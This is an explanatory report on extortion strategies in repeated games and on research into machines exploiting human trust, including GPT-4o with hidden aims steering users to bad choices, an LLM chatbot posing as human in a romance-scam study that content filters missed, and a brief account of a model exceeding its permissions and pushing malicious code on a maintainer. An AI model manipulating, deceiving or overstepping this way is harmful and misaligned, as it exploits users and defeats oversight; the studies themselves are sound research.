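The program never cooperates right after the person defects. After the person cooperates, it cooperates a little more than half the time.

Suppose the person always cooperates, so that only the first and third rows matter. Write x for the share of rounds in which the program cooperates. In a long game this share settles at the value where

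x = (9/13)x + (7/13)(1 − x),

which gives x = 7/11. Both players therefore cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11, and the program cheats the person in the other 4. Their average scores are:

- Program: (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73
- Person: (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91

If the person always defects, the program does too, and each gets 1 point a round. If the person always cooperates, the person gets 10/11 of a point more than that and the program gets 30/11 more, three times as much. The program's total, about 3.7 points a round, is also higher than the 3 it would get from steady mutual cooperation.

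A person who tosses a coin each round scores in between, with 1.52 points to the program's 2.56. The program gains 1.56 over the baseline of 1 point each and the person gains 0.52, again a ratio of three to one.

### Why the ratio never changes

In a long game, the program gains three times as much as the person, no matter how the person plays. Press and Dyson proved this for a family of rules by showing that each one makes a certain determinant equal zero, so they called the rules zero-determinant strategies. A shorter argument is enough to prove it for this program.

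Let a be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, b the share in which only the program does, and c the share in which only the person does. The program cooperates in a + b of all rounds. According to its rule, it also cooperates in (9a + 7c)/13 of them. Over a long game these must be equal, so

13(a + b) = 9a + 7c, which simplifies to 7c = 4a + 13b.

Now measure each player's average gain over the 1 point from mutual defection. The program gains 2 points when both cooperate, loses 1 when only it cooperates, and gains 4 when only the person does:

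- Program's gain: 2a − b + 4c
- Person's gain: 2a + 4b − c

The program's gain minus three times the person's gain equals 7c − 4a − 13b. The program's rule makes this zero, so the program's gain is always three times the person's.

This calculation holds for any strategy the person uses. They can make both gains larger or smaller, but they can't change the ratio between them, even if they remember the whole game and the program remembers only one round.

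The ratio is called the extortion factor, and whoever writes the program can choose it. Press and Dyson's formulas give these averages when the person always cooperates:

| Extortion factor | Program's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |

A factor of 1 is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the rules that produce it. As the factor rises, the program's average approaches 4.33, but the person's falls towards the 1 point they could get by defecting, so they have less reason to cooperate.

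Generous strategies use the same mathematics as extortion, but in the other person's favour. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) describes them as ensuring that the player using them never earns more than the partner. The generous program tested on people cooperates in the first round and always cooperates after the person does. After the person defects, it cooperates 18% of the time if it had cooperated and 36% if both had defected.

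| | Person always cooperates | Person always defects | Person's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate program | Program 3.73, person 1.91 | Program 1, person 1 | 0.91 |
| Generous program | Program 3, person 3 | Program 0.69, person 2.23 | 0.77 |

A person who cares only about money should therefore cooperate fully with both programs, and has slightly more to gain from cooperating with the extortionate one.

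### Refusing to be extorted

A person who defects to resist extortion gives up some money, but the program loses three times as much. Press and Dyson compare this to rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. Refusing makes sense if the other player might respond by offering better terms, but it achieves nothing against a program that never changes its rule.

A tit-for-tat player automatically refuses extortion. Over a long game, tit-for-tat gives both players the same average score, while the extortionate program makes its own gain above 1 point a round three times as large as its partner's. Both conditions can hold only if neither player gains anything, so each averages 1 point a round. Two extortionate programs also hold each other to 1 point, which is why Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen find that extortion doesn't last in large populations where successful strategies spread.

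Extortion therefore works on people who adjust their play to earn more, and fails on those who insist on equal treatment. Experiments can show which kind of player is more common.

### When people didn't know what they were playing

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Germany play 60 rounds for money. Each student played against one of four programs, either one of the two above or a milder version with a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3. The researchers didn't say whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Since six students at a time sat in the same room behind partitions, many may have assumed that they were playing each other.

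| Program | Students | Program's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts. But they earned less than the generous programs, because students cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it rose from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. By then, a third of the students facing extortion were refusing to cooperate at all.

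Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal as costly punishment, which means giving up money to reduce somebody else's earnings. Against the strongly extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. The program therefore lost about 2.6 times as much as the student, close to the ratio of 3 that its rule would produce in a long game. Punishment would be hard to distinguish from self-interest in a game between two humans, because defecting is the best reply to somebody who always defects. Here the researchers knew the program's rule, so they knew that defecting cost the student money.

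It is less clear whether the students meant to punish anybody. They cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent cooperated and 22% after it defected. Copying the other player out of habit would produce the same pattern, and would also lead to less cooperation with a program that defects more. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (2026) points out that researchers still dispute why people punish at all.

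The students may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated, yet students learned to cooperate with them. But the strongly generous program was easier to learn from, because after both sides defect it cooperates in the next round about a third of the time. The extortionate one never does, so the student has to cooperate at least once while the program defects before it responds.

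McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, looked at the same data using simulated learners. A learner that tried only to increase its own payoff ended up cooperating with both kinds of program. One that tried to raise the two players' combined payoff and keep their payoffs equal did not fully cooperate with the extortionate program, and neither had the students. This supports the fairness explanation. However, the simulated learners, unlike the students, could compare what their current strategy earned with what another would have earned, so slow learning may still explain part of the result.

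### When people knew it was a computer

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students in China play either the strongly extortionate or the strongly generous program, in eight groups of 32. Some played about 60 rounds and others about 500. Half were told they would play "a fixed computer program", and the rest were told only that they had a fixed opponent.

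| Rounds | Told it was a computer? | Which program earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No clear difference |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate (2.94 against 2.26 a round) |

Extortion won only when people both knew that they faced a computer and played 500 rounds. In that group, people cooperated in 68% of rounds with the extortionate program and 65% with the generous one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extortionate program's average score rose to 3.13 points per round in the last 60 rounds, significantly more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation.

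*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper that covers only these two groups, reports the students' earnings. Students earned 1.70 points a round against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one, a difference of about 1.04 points. The extortionate program earned 0.68 points a round more than the generous one.

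The generous program is a weak standard of comparison, however, because it often doesn't punish defection. The extortionate program's 2.94 over the whole game was slightly less than the 3 each player would get if both always cooperated. A tit-for-tat program would have earned at most 3, and less if students sometimes defected. No group played against one, so the experiment doesn't show how much more extortion earns than a fair program that retaliates.

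McAvoy and colleagues write that the difference in cooperation between extortionate and generous programs disappears when people know they face a computer. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' data, it disappeared only in the long game. In the 60-round game, students who knew they faced a computer still cooperated significantly more with the generous program.

### Why people gave in

One explanation is that people stop punishing unfairness when they know it comes from a machine. The 500-round game in which students weren't told they were playing a computer supports this. These students had just as long to learn that cooperation pays, but their cooperation with the extortionate program fell over the game. Among students who knew it was a computer, cooperation rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

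These students also put up with being cheated, cooperating 61% of the time in the round after the extortionate program defected. The German students, who didn't know what they were playing, cooperated only 22% of the time after a defection. That figure combines all four programs in a much shorter game, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues also find, within their own experiment, that people cooperated more after a defection if they knew it came from a computer.

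The other explanation is that the students worked out how to earn the most. Cooperation was their best reply, and they had pen and paper to record each round. Their cooperation increased for about half the game, as one would expect if they were learning. If they had begun by assuming the machine was cooperative and never questioned it, they would have cooperated often from the start.

The best reply is hard to find because defecting always earns more in the current round. Xu and colleagues calculate that, after both players have cooperated, defecting earns an average of 3.77 points in the next round and cooperating earns 2.08. If the player defects, the program is then certain to defect. For somebody who otherwise always cooperates, one such defection gains about 1.7 points at once and loses about 2.3 over the following rounds, but the program's random moves make that loss hard to see.

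On this explanation, people are exploited even though they don't mistakenly trust the machine. Their cooperation is warranted in the sense that it earns them 1.91 points a round instead of 1. A warning that the machine is unfair wouldn't help someone who had already worked out its rule, but the option to leave the game would. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can't avoid extortion in this game without that option. Someone who could get 2 points a round elsewhere would have no reason to accept 1.91.

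Both explanations can be true. Knowing that the opponent is a machine may remove the wish to punish it, and a long game gives people time to discover that giving in raises their own payoff. This would explain why neither telling people they faced a machine nor lengthening the game was enough on its own.

It is still unclear what the disclosure changed. Students who read the phrase "fixed computer program" learned that they faced a machine, but could also infer that nothing they did would change its strategy. Some may not have been angry at being cheated by a computer, while others may have wanted to punish it but seen no point. Wang, Zhou and colleagues ask whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy in the same way. The answer matters for LLMs because people may expect an LLM to respond to punishment, and may therefore keep resisting it.

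In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, disclosure instead reduced cooperation with a program that rewarded cooperation. Both results would make sense if people reciprocate cooperation less and punish defection less when they know they are playing a machine.

### Do people retaliate less against machines?

Neto, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies*, tested this more directly. They had 304 people play 30 rounds against an opponent described as human and 30 against one described as a computer. The same program played both. In each round the person moved first and the program responded. The researchers worked out which of four strategies best matched each person's play.

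People were three times as likely to play tit-for-tat as to cooperate unconditionally when they faced the supposed human, but only 1.6 times as likely when they faced the computer. The study was mainly about hormones, and two thirds of the participants had inhaled one, but those who took a placebo also preferred tit-for-tat by about three to one with the supposed human and had almost no preference with the computer.

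Although Neto and colleagues designed the program to imitate a human player, its terms resembled extortion. It returned cooperation 67% of the time and defection 90% of the time. With the payoffs used, this gives:

| | Person's average per round | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Person always cooperates | $1.34 | $2.33 |
| Person always defects | $1.20 | $0.90 |

When a person always cooperated, they gained 14 cents a round and the program gained $1.43. People therefore seem more willing to let a partner keep most of the gain when they think it is a computer, even in a game of only 30 rounds.

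Neto and colleagues offer two reasons. People may not see a computer's defection as a breach of trust because they don't think it was deliberate, or they may think that a computer can't learn from punishment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' experiment leaves both possibilities open.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated a harmful decision to a machine avoided punishment more easily than those who delegated it to another person. A company might therefore face less resistance to unfair terms if a program imposed them than if an employee did.

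The bargaining experiments, in which people rejected an AI's unequal offers about as often as a human's, or more often, make this less certain. One difference is that people can see immediately how unequal an ultimatum offer is, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma they have to infer the inequality from many rounds of partly random play.

### When extortion is worth trying

An extortionate program can still benefit its owner when people resist it, if the owner values winning as well as earning. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had people play 49 rounds against each other. In some pairs, a player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than their partner.

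People cooperated 55% of the time without a bonus and 35% of the time with a €10 bonus. Some players without the bonus played much like the generous programs, while some with it behaved like extortioners. The extortioners' partners often defected in response, but this didn't make the extortioners more cooperative in later rounds. Excluding the bonus, the extortioners earned less than the generous players, so extortion paid only because of the €10. The researchers identified both types from how their games went, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned strategies.

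A business could create a similar incentive by judging its bargaining software on how far it outperforms the other side. The software might then keep demanding an unfair share even when fairer terms would earn the business more.

In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people tried to extort each other, but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing their own. In other games, attempts at extortion just destroyed cooperation. A fixed program has an advantage over a human extortioner because it never changes its strategy when its partner resists.

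### Learning to extort

Researchers wrote the rules for all the programs that people faced in these experiments. More recent work shows that programs can also learn to extort through training, though so far these programs have been tested in the prisoner's dilemma only against other programs.

Language models don't appear to extort by default. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered them in a tournament against 240 established strategies. The models tended to cooperate first, respond to provocation and forgive, which is closer to tit-for-tat or a generous strategy than to an extortionate one.

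Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks to find out how extortion develops. They first trained a network against many opponents with randomly chosen rules. It learned to work out each opponent's rule during a 100-round game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this network and trained a second one against it. The second network was not given an extortionate rule, but it learned to extort the first by exploiting how the first adapted.

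The Chinese students were also vulnerable because they adapted to an opponent that didn't adapt to them. When Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate networks against each other, both became more cooperative. That outcome depends on each side being able to change the other's strategy, and a person can't change the strategy of a fixed program.

A trained program can take more than an extortionate rule allows. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both copies learned only to increase their own scores, they ended up defecting and each got 1 point a round. The researchers then trained one copy to influence how the other learned. That copy averaged 3.96 points a round, and its opponent averaged 0.10.

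During training, the first copy cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the second copy cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. This goes beyond Press and Dyson's extortion, which always leaves the partner with at least as much as mutual defection. The second copy lost so much because it treated the first as fixed while the first was changing. A person could avoid the same loss without understanding any of this, because defecting in every round guarantees at least 1 point per round.

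## Machines trained or instructed to exploit people

Garcia Segura and colleagues' program could practise on its partner throughout training, but no person would play that many games. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) therefore built a model of how people choose and trained a program to exploit that model. They then had the program play real people for small sums of money.

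### Practising on a model of people

The method starts with people playing a game in which nobody is trying to influence them. A small neural network learns from the records to predict each person's next choice. The researchers then freeze this network and train a second program against it for hundreds of thousands of steps. The second program learns by reinforcement, trying different moves and gradually favouring those that lead to a higher total score. It can therefore learn to give something up early in a game to gain more later.

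When the program plays a real person, the network keeps a running summary of the person's choices. The program uses this summary to pick its next move, so it can treat two people differently if they react differently.

Dezfouli and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the simplest, a person chooses between two squares 100 times and earns a cent whenever the chosen square holds a reward. The program decides when each square holds one. It is designed to make the person prefer one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The network learned from 484 people's choices. The program then played 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time.

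It did this by timing the rewards. In simulations, it tended to reward the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. A program trained the same way against a standard learning algorithm got only 58% of choices onto the target when tested on the model of people, compared with 76% for the first program. The first program had therefore learned something specific to people.

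The program steered people toward the target square, but this needn't have reduced their rewards. Somebody who always chose the target would collect its 25 rewards, and somebody who chose by tossing a coin would also collect 25 on average.

In another task, people had to press a key for most signals but not for a rare one. They made 11.7 errors on average when a trained program set the order of the signals and 9.5 when the order was random. This program received no information about the person doing the task. It relied on what the model had learned from 770 other people, and placed more of the rare signals late in the task, when people tended to make more errors.

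### Ten rounds of trust

The third task was a trust game, in which steering people can cost them money. In each of ten rounds, the person received 20 units and chose how many to send to the program. The amount sent tripled, and the program returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount.

If the person sends x units and the program returns a share r, the person gets back 3xr. Sending money pays only if 3xr is more than x, so the share returned must be above one third. For somebody who sends all 20 units, the program's options look like this:

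| Share returned | Person ends the round with | Program ends the round with |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 |
| 25% | 15 | 45 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 45 | 15 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 |

The model of human players was trained on 232 people who each played ten rounds, so the network had only 2,320 decisions to learn from. The paper says these people faced a "random investor", but they were the investors. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* links to a version of the game with random repayments, so the repayments were probably what was random. The clearest pattern was that people sent more after a round in which they got a larger share back.

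Dezfouli and colleagues trained one program to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. They tested the profit-seeking program on 209 people and the fair one on 155.

The profit-seeking program began with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If somebody sent very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to send more. Suppose a person sends 4 units, and will send 16 next time if the program is generous but only 4 again if it isn't. Being generous would then bring the program 12 more units from that person in the next round.

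| | Returns 75%, then 25% | Returns 25% both times |
|---|---|---|
| Program keeps in the first round | 3 | 9 |
| Program keeps in the second round | 36 | 9 |
| Program's total | 39 | 18 |
| Person's total | 41 | 38 |

The program gives up 6 units in the first round to gain 27 in the second. The person finishes with 41 units, compared with 40 if they had sent nothing. As in the one-shot trust game, a person can gain slightly from trusting a machine that takes nearly all of the benefit.

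The fair program had to be generous early on too. Both players finish a round with the same amount when

20 − x + 3xr = 3x(1 − r), which gives r = (4x − 20)/6x.

The fair share to return is one half if the person sends all 20 units and one third if they send 10. If they send fewer than 5, the program ends up with less than the person even when it returns nothing, so it can balance the totals only by getting the person to send more. It therefore made large repayments early in the game to people who sent little, much as the profit-seeking program did.

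A person can't tell the two apart by their early generosity. The difference shows only once the person has begun to send larger amounts and has more money at risk. Experience is a good guide to a machine that treats people consistently, but this program made money partly by first building a good record.

### How much the program gained

The profit-seeking program earned significantly more than the fair one and more than random repayments did. The comparison with the fair program comes close to measuring how exploitable people are.

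Dezfouli and colleagues report the earnings only in charts. In the supplement's chart of simulated games, profit-seeking programs appear to have earned roughly 260 to 300 units over the ten rounds, depending on how the researchers set up the training. The program they chose did slightly worse against people than in simulation.

By comparison, a machine that always returned half would earn 300 units from somebody who sent everything, and that person would also earn 300. So the trained program seems to have earned no more than an honest machine could earn from someone who trusted it completely. It did well because people didn't trust it completely, and they wouldn't have completely trusted an honest machine either.

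It is less clear whether people lost money. Because the amount sent triples, people got back more than they sent only if they sent more than half of what the program finally earned. If the program earned 260 units from someone, that person had to send at least 130 of their 200 units (65%) to avoid a loss.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the training added to the profit. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test a simple rule, such as returning half in the early rounds and nothing in the later ones, so some of the profit may have come from a strategy that needs no model of human choice.

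It is also unclear whether these people knew they were trusting a machine, because neither the paper nor its supplement reports what the researchers told players about their partner. The experiment shows that a program can exploit people's trust, but if players thought they were dealing with another person, it doesn't show what they would risk with a partner they knew was a machine.

The stakes were also small. Each unit was worth one cent, so somebody who sent nothing earned $2 on top of a fixed payment of 40 cents. The game lasted ten rounds, and its rules never changed. A program trained for it would need new data to play a different game. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that the method can fail if the program pushes people into situations missing from the model's training data, where its predictions may be poor.

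An extortionate strategy, which follows a fixed rule, doesn't have that weakness. But it reacts only to the previous round, while the trained program used the person's history and the number of rounds left, so it could stop repaying just when the person had no time to respond.

Some people are probably easier to steer than others. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) revisited this type of manipulation using networks small enough for researchers to see how each part works. In the task with two squares, the manipulation changed how people responded when they got no reward, but not when they got one. This fits the earlier simulations, in which the program kept people choosing the target with only occasional rewards.

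George and colleagues also found that people's normal habits of choice predicted how far the manipulation would shift them. The correlation was −0.60, so those habits accounted for about 36% of the variation between people. The researchers suggest using models of these habits to detect manipulation before it affects behaviour, but a company could presumably use them to find the customers who are easiest to steer. The results come from the tasks with squares and signals, so it is not yet known whether the same people would also send too much money in a trust game.

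### An adviser with a hidden aim

In the trust game, the program could influence people only through the money it returned, but a language model can also give them reasons, true or false. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with GPT-4o, which had secret instructions to steer some of them towards a bad choice.

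Some participants made decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others about personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one of which was best. The three bad purchases were a product that showed signs of not existing, one that was over budget, and one that locked the buyer into ongoing fees. Participants rated the options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

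The neutral version of the AI was instructed to help the user. The manipulative version had a scoring rule that gave it 100 points if the user chose a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. A third version had the same hidden aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three versions had the user's answers to a short personality test.

| | Neutral AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
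|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: switched to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The AI's hidden aim more than doubled switches to harmful options for purchases and more than tripled them for personal problems. The paper's figures for purchases are inconsistent, however. Its abstract gives 35.8% with the neutral AI and 62.3% with the manipulative one, a difference of about 26 percentage points, while its other figures give 33. The effect is large in either case.

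These people knew they were talking to an AI, because Sabour and colleagues presented the experiment as a study of personalised AI advice, but they didn't know that the AI had an aim of its own. Players in a trust game can see that their partner profits by keeping the money, and a shopper haggling with a sales chatbot knows that it works for the shop. People who ask an assistant for advice have less reason to suspect a conflict of interest.

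Few participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked directly. Among those who discussed purchases, 13% did so with the manipulative AI and 29% with the AI that also had the list of tactics. The list made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective at changing people's choices. Most people in both groups still called the AI helpful (87% and 79%, compared with 98% for the neutral version).

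The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by accepting bad advice, and nobody could check the AI's claims against a real product. People might be more careful when spending their own money. The experiment also had no human adviser with the same hidden aim, so it can't show whether people are easier to manipulate when the adviser is a machine.

It also does not establish that people who trust AI more are easier to exploit. Participants with more trust in AI made somewhat worse financial decisions, but that link could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

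Over time, bad advice can damage an adviser's reputation. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people's trust fell slightly over a series of AI explanations, some of them deliberately misleading. Trust tended to be lower after longer runs of misleading explanations and higher after longer runs of correct ones. This protects people from an adviser that constantly misleads them, but less so from one that usually gives good advice and saves the bad advice for high-stakes decisions, as the profit-seeking program did with its repayments.

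### When people think the chatbot is human

A machine can also avoid any suspicion people have of machines by posing as a person. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studies this in romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment.

The researchers told participants that they would chat with two people for a week, for a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a person, and the other was an LLM agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and told to deny being an AI. Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each partner, and both partners followed a trust-building plan based on real scams. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

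Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the chatbot's app and 18% installed the human's. They also reported trusting the chatbot more than the human (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest in emotional trust. They sent the chatbot between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one participant called it "a very good listener".

Participants in the romance experiment trusted what they believed was a human. Some briefly doubted that the chatbot was a person, but none had agreed to befriend a machine. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a program got more cooperation when people thought it was human. The romance experiment is therefore weak evidence of how far people trust a chatbot that is identified as one, though it does show what they could lose if they can't recognise one.

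The app result is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The same 22 people received both requests, and 10 installed the chatbot's app while 4 installed the human's. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the chatbot's, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, the figure would be 18%. The apps also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the chatbot a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful.

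The human partners were recruited from a university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and may be working under threat. The chatbot was also more attentive than the human partners, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that attention from the effect of what it wrote. That distinction may not matter much to a criminal, because a machine can supply constant attention cheaply.

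Existing safeguards did little to prevent this. Although the models were trained to disclose that they are AI, they did not do so when instructed to pose as human. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. Most messages in these conversations are friendly and harmless, so a filter for harmful text has nothing to flag until someone asks for money.

### From opinions to money

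The experiments so far involved a few hundred people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied influence in over 80,000 participants across two years of research. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

Much of that evidence concerns politics. In three experiments, AISI had more than 76,000 people discuss over 700 political issues with 19 models. The models' persuasiveness depended most on further training to persuade and on the instructions they received, and both made their statements less accurate. A more persuasive model may therefore deserve less trust than a less persuasive one. As in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, whoever sets the model's aim strongly influences what it does to people.

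AISI has also measured whether AI persuasion changes what people do, not only their opinions. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment with 14,779 British adults in which a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%. When people could give away a £1 bonus, AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

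These results show that AI can persuade people to give money, but not that it exploited them, because someone who gives 50p to a charity may be glad they did. A fraudster could try to use the same persuasive ability to raise money for a false cause, though people may become more guarded as the sums rise above £1.

Attachment could make people slower to leave a machine that treats them badly. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Gausen (2025) reported that people in AISI's longer studies wanted more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Attachment was strongest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking. In the repeated games described earlier, people protected themselves by withdrawing cooperation from a dishonest partner, which is harder if they want the conversation to continue.

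A model may try to manipulate people without being instructed to. AISI describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model given a cyber security problem went beyond what it was allowed to do. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

### What an automated scam costs

A company or criminal will use a machine to exploit people only if doing so earns more than it costs. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) examines whether language models can be profitable in a simple online marketplace fraud, in which the victim pays a delivery fee for something that never arrives. The scammer pays for the model's messages in every conversation, including those that bring in nothing. The fraud is therefore profitable only if the messages are very cheap, most of the conversations are with people who will pay, or each payment is large enough to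 cover the failures.

Suppose, for example, that a conversation costs 5 cents and the delivery fee is $10. The scam would then cover the cost of its messages even if only one person in 200 fell for it.

Refusing unfair offers protects people in bargaining, but this protection would be weaker against a scammer who can send messages cheaply. In this example, the scammer loses less than $10 when 199 people refuse, so their wariness does nothing to protect the one person who pays.

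Besides messages, a scammer has to pay for accounts, phone numbers and ways to find victims. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, the security company Human Security estimated in July 2026 that a scam outfit could run an AI-enhanced phone farm, a set of phones for operating many fake accounts, for $2,790 a month. At $10 a victim, the outfit would need 279 payments a month to cover the phone farm alone. Romance fraud can bring in far more from each victim. The same article cites an FBI figure of nearly $930 million in romance fraud losses over a year.

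Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 romance-baiting insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But none described a scam that ran without people. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

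Romance-baiting takes weeks of daily messages, which makes it more expensive to automate, but Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices to remove this obstacle. In the compound division they examined most closely, 87% of the roughly 300 staff found victims and built their trust, work that the researchers' chatbot did well. The gangs leave the last stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, to their most experienced people, and insiders considered this stage too important to trust to a machine.

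## How current language models behave when they are trusted

When Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, it steered people towards bad choices. Without such an aim, older models often cooperated more than people do. Newer models cooperate mainly when doing so raises their own payoff, which it usually doesn't in a single encounter.

### Older models were often kinder than people

Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* reviews fifteen comparisons of LLMs with people in strategic games, published between 2022 and 2026. In most of the bargaining and cooperation games, the models were fairer or more cooperative than people. For example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people, so anyone who expected it to cooperate was right more often than not.

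That was the only cooperation rate Teo could verify, because the review relies largely on abstracts, which seldom give the size of a difference. Many of the studies took their human data from other people's experiments, and a few had no human data. Most of the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or others from the same period.

Two of the studies show how much the older models differed. Fontana and colleagues had three models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random. By Teo's account, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than a typical person, and Llama 3 cooperated less. Akata and colleagues found GPT-4 much harsher. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), after its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating. This strategy, called grim trigger, would punish a person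 heavily for one mistake.

New papers can still report very cooperative models if the models they test are small or old. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models, including Falcon 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When partners changed between rounds, several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for people.

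### Newer models cooperate when it pays

In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models played four games against each other, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. In single games, the newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

In this version of the trust game, both players choose at once. A truster who invests gets 10 if the recipient shares and 0 if the recipient keeps everything. A truster who doesn't invest gets 6 or 4 in those two cases. If the recipient shares with probability q, investing pays on average if

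10q > 6q + 4(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 1/2.

The newer models shared far less often than that, so trusting them wasn't warranted. A truster who invested would usually have ended up with 0 instead of keeping 4.

However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the experiment shows only how these models behave when given a selfish goal. The results are still relevant to sales chatbots, since a shop may well give its chatbot a similar goal.

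The same models, with the same goal, cooperated much more under other rules. Tewolde and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means that everybody defected and 100% that everybody cooperated:

| Rules | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Single game | 7% |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% |
| New partner each round, with a record of that partner's past games | 32% |
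| The same, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| A mediator that can play for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on what each player does | 80% |

The models' stated reasons for cooperating were mostly self-interested. This makes their conduct fairly predictable, but it also means their cooperation depends on whether the partner can reward or punish them. A shopper making a one-time purchase, such as a mattress, has little power to do either. Public reviews might help, but the models cooperated much less when they met a new partner and knew only that partner's record than when they kept the same partner.

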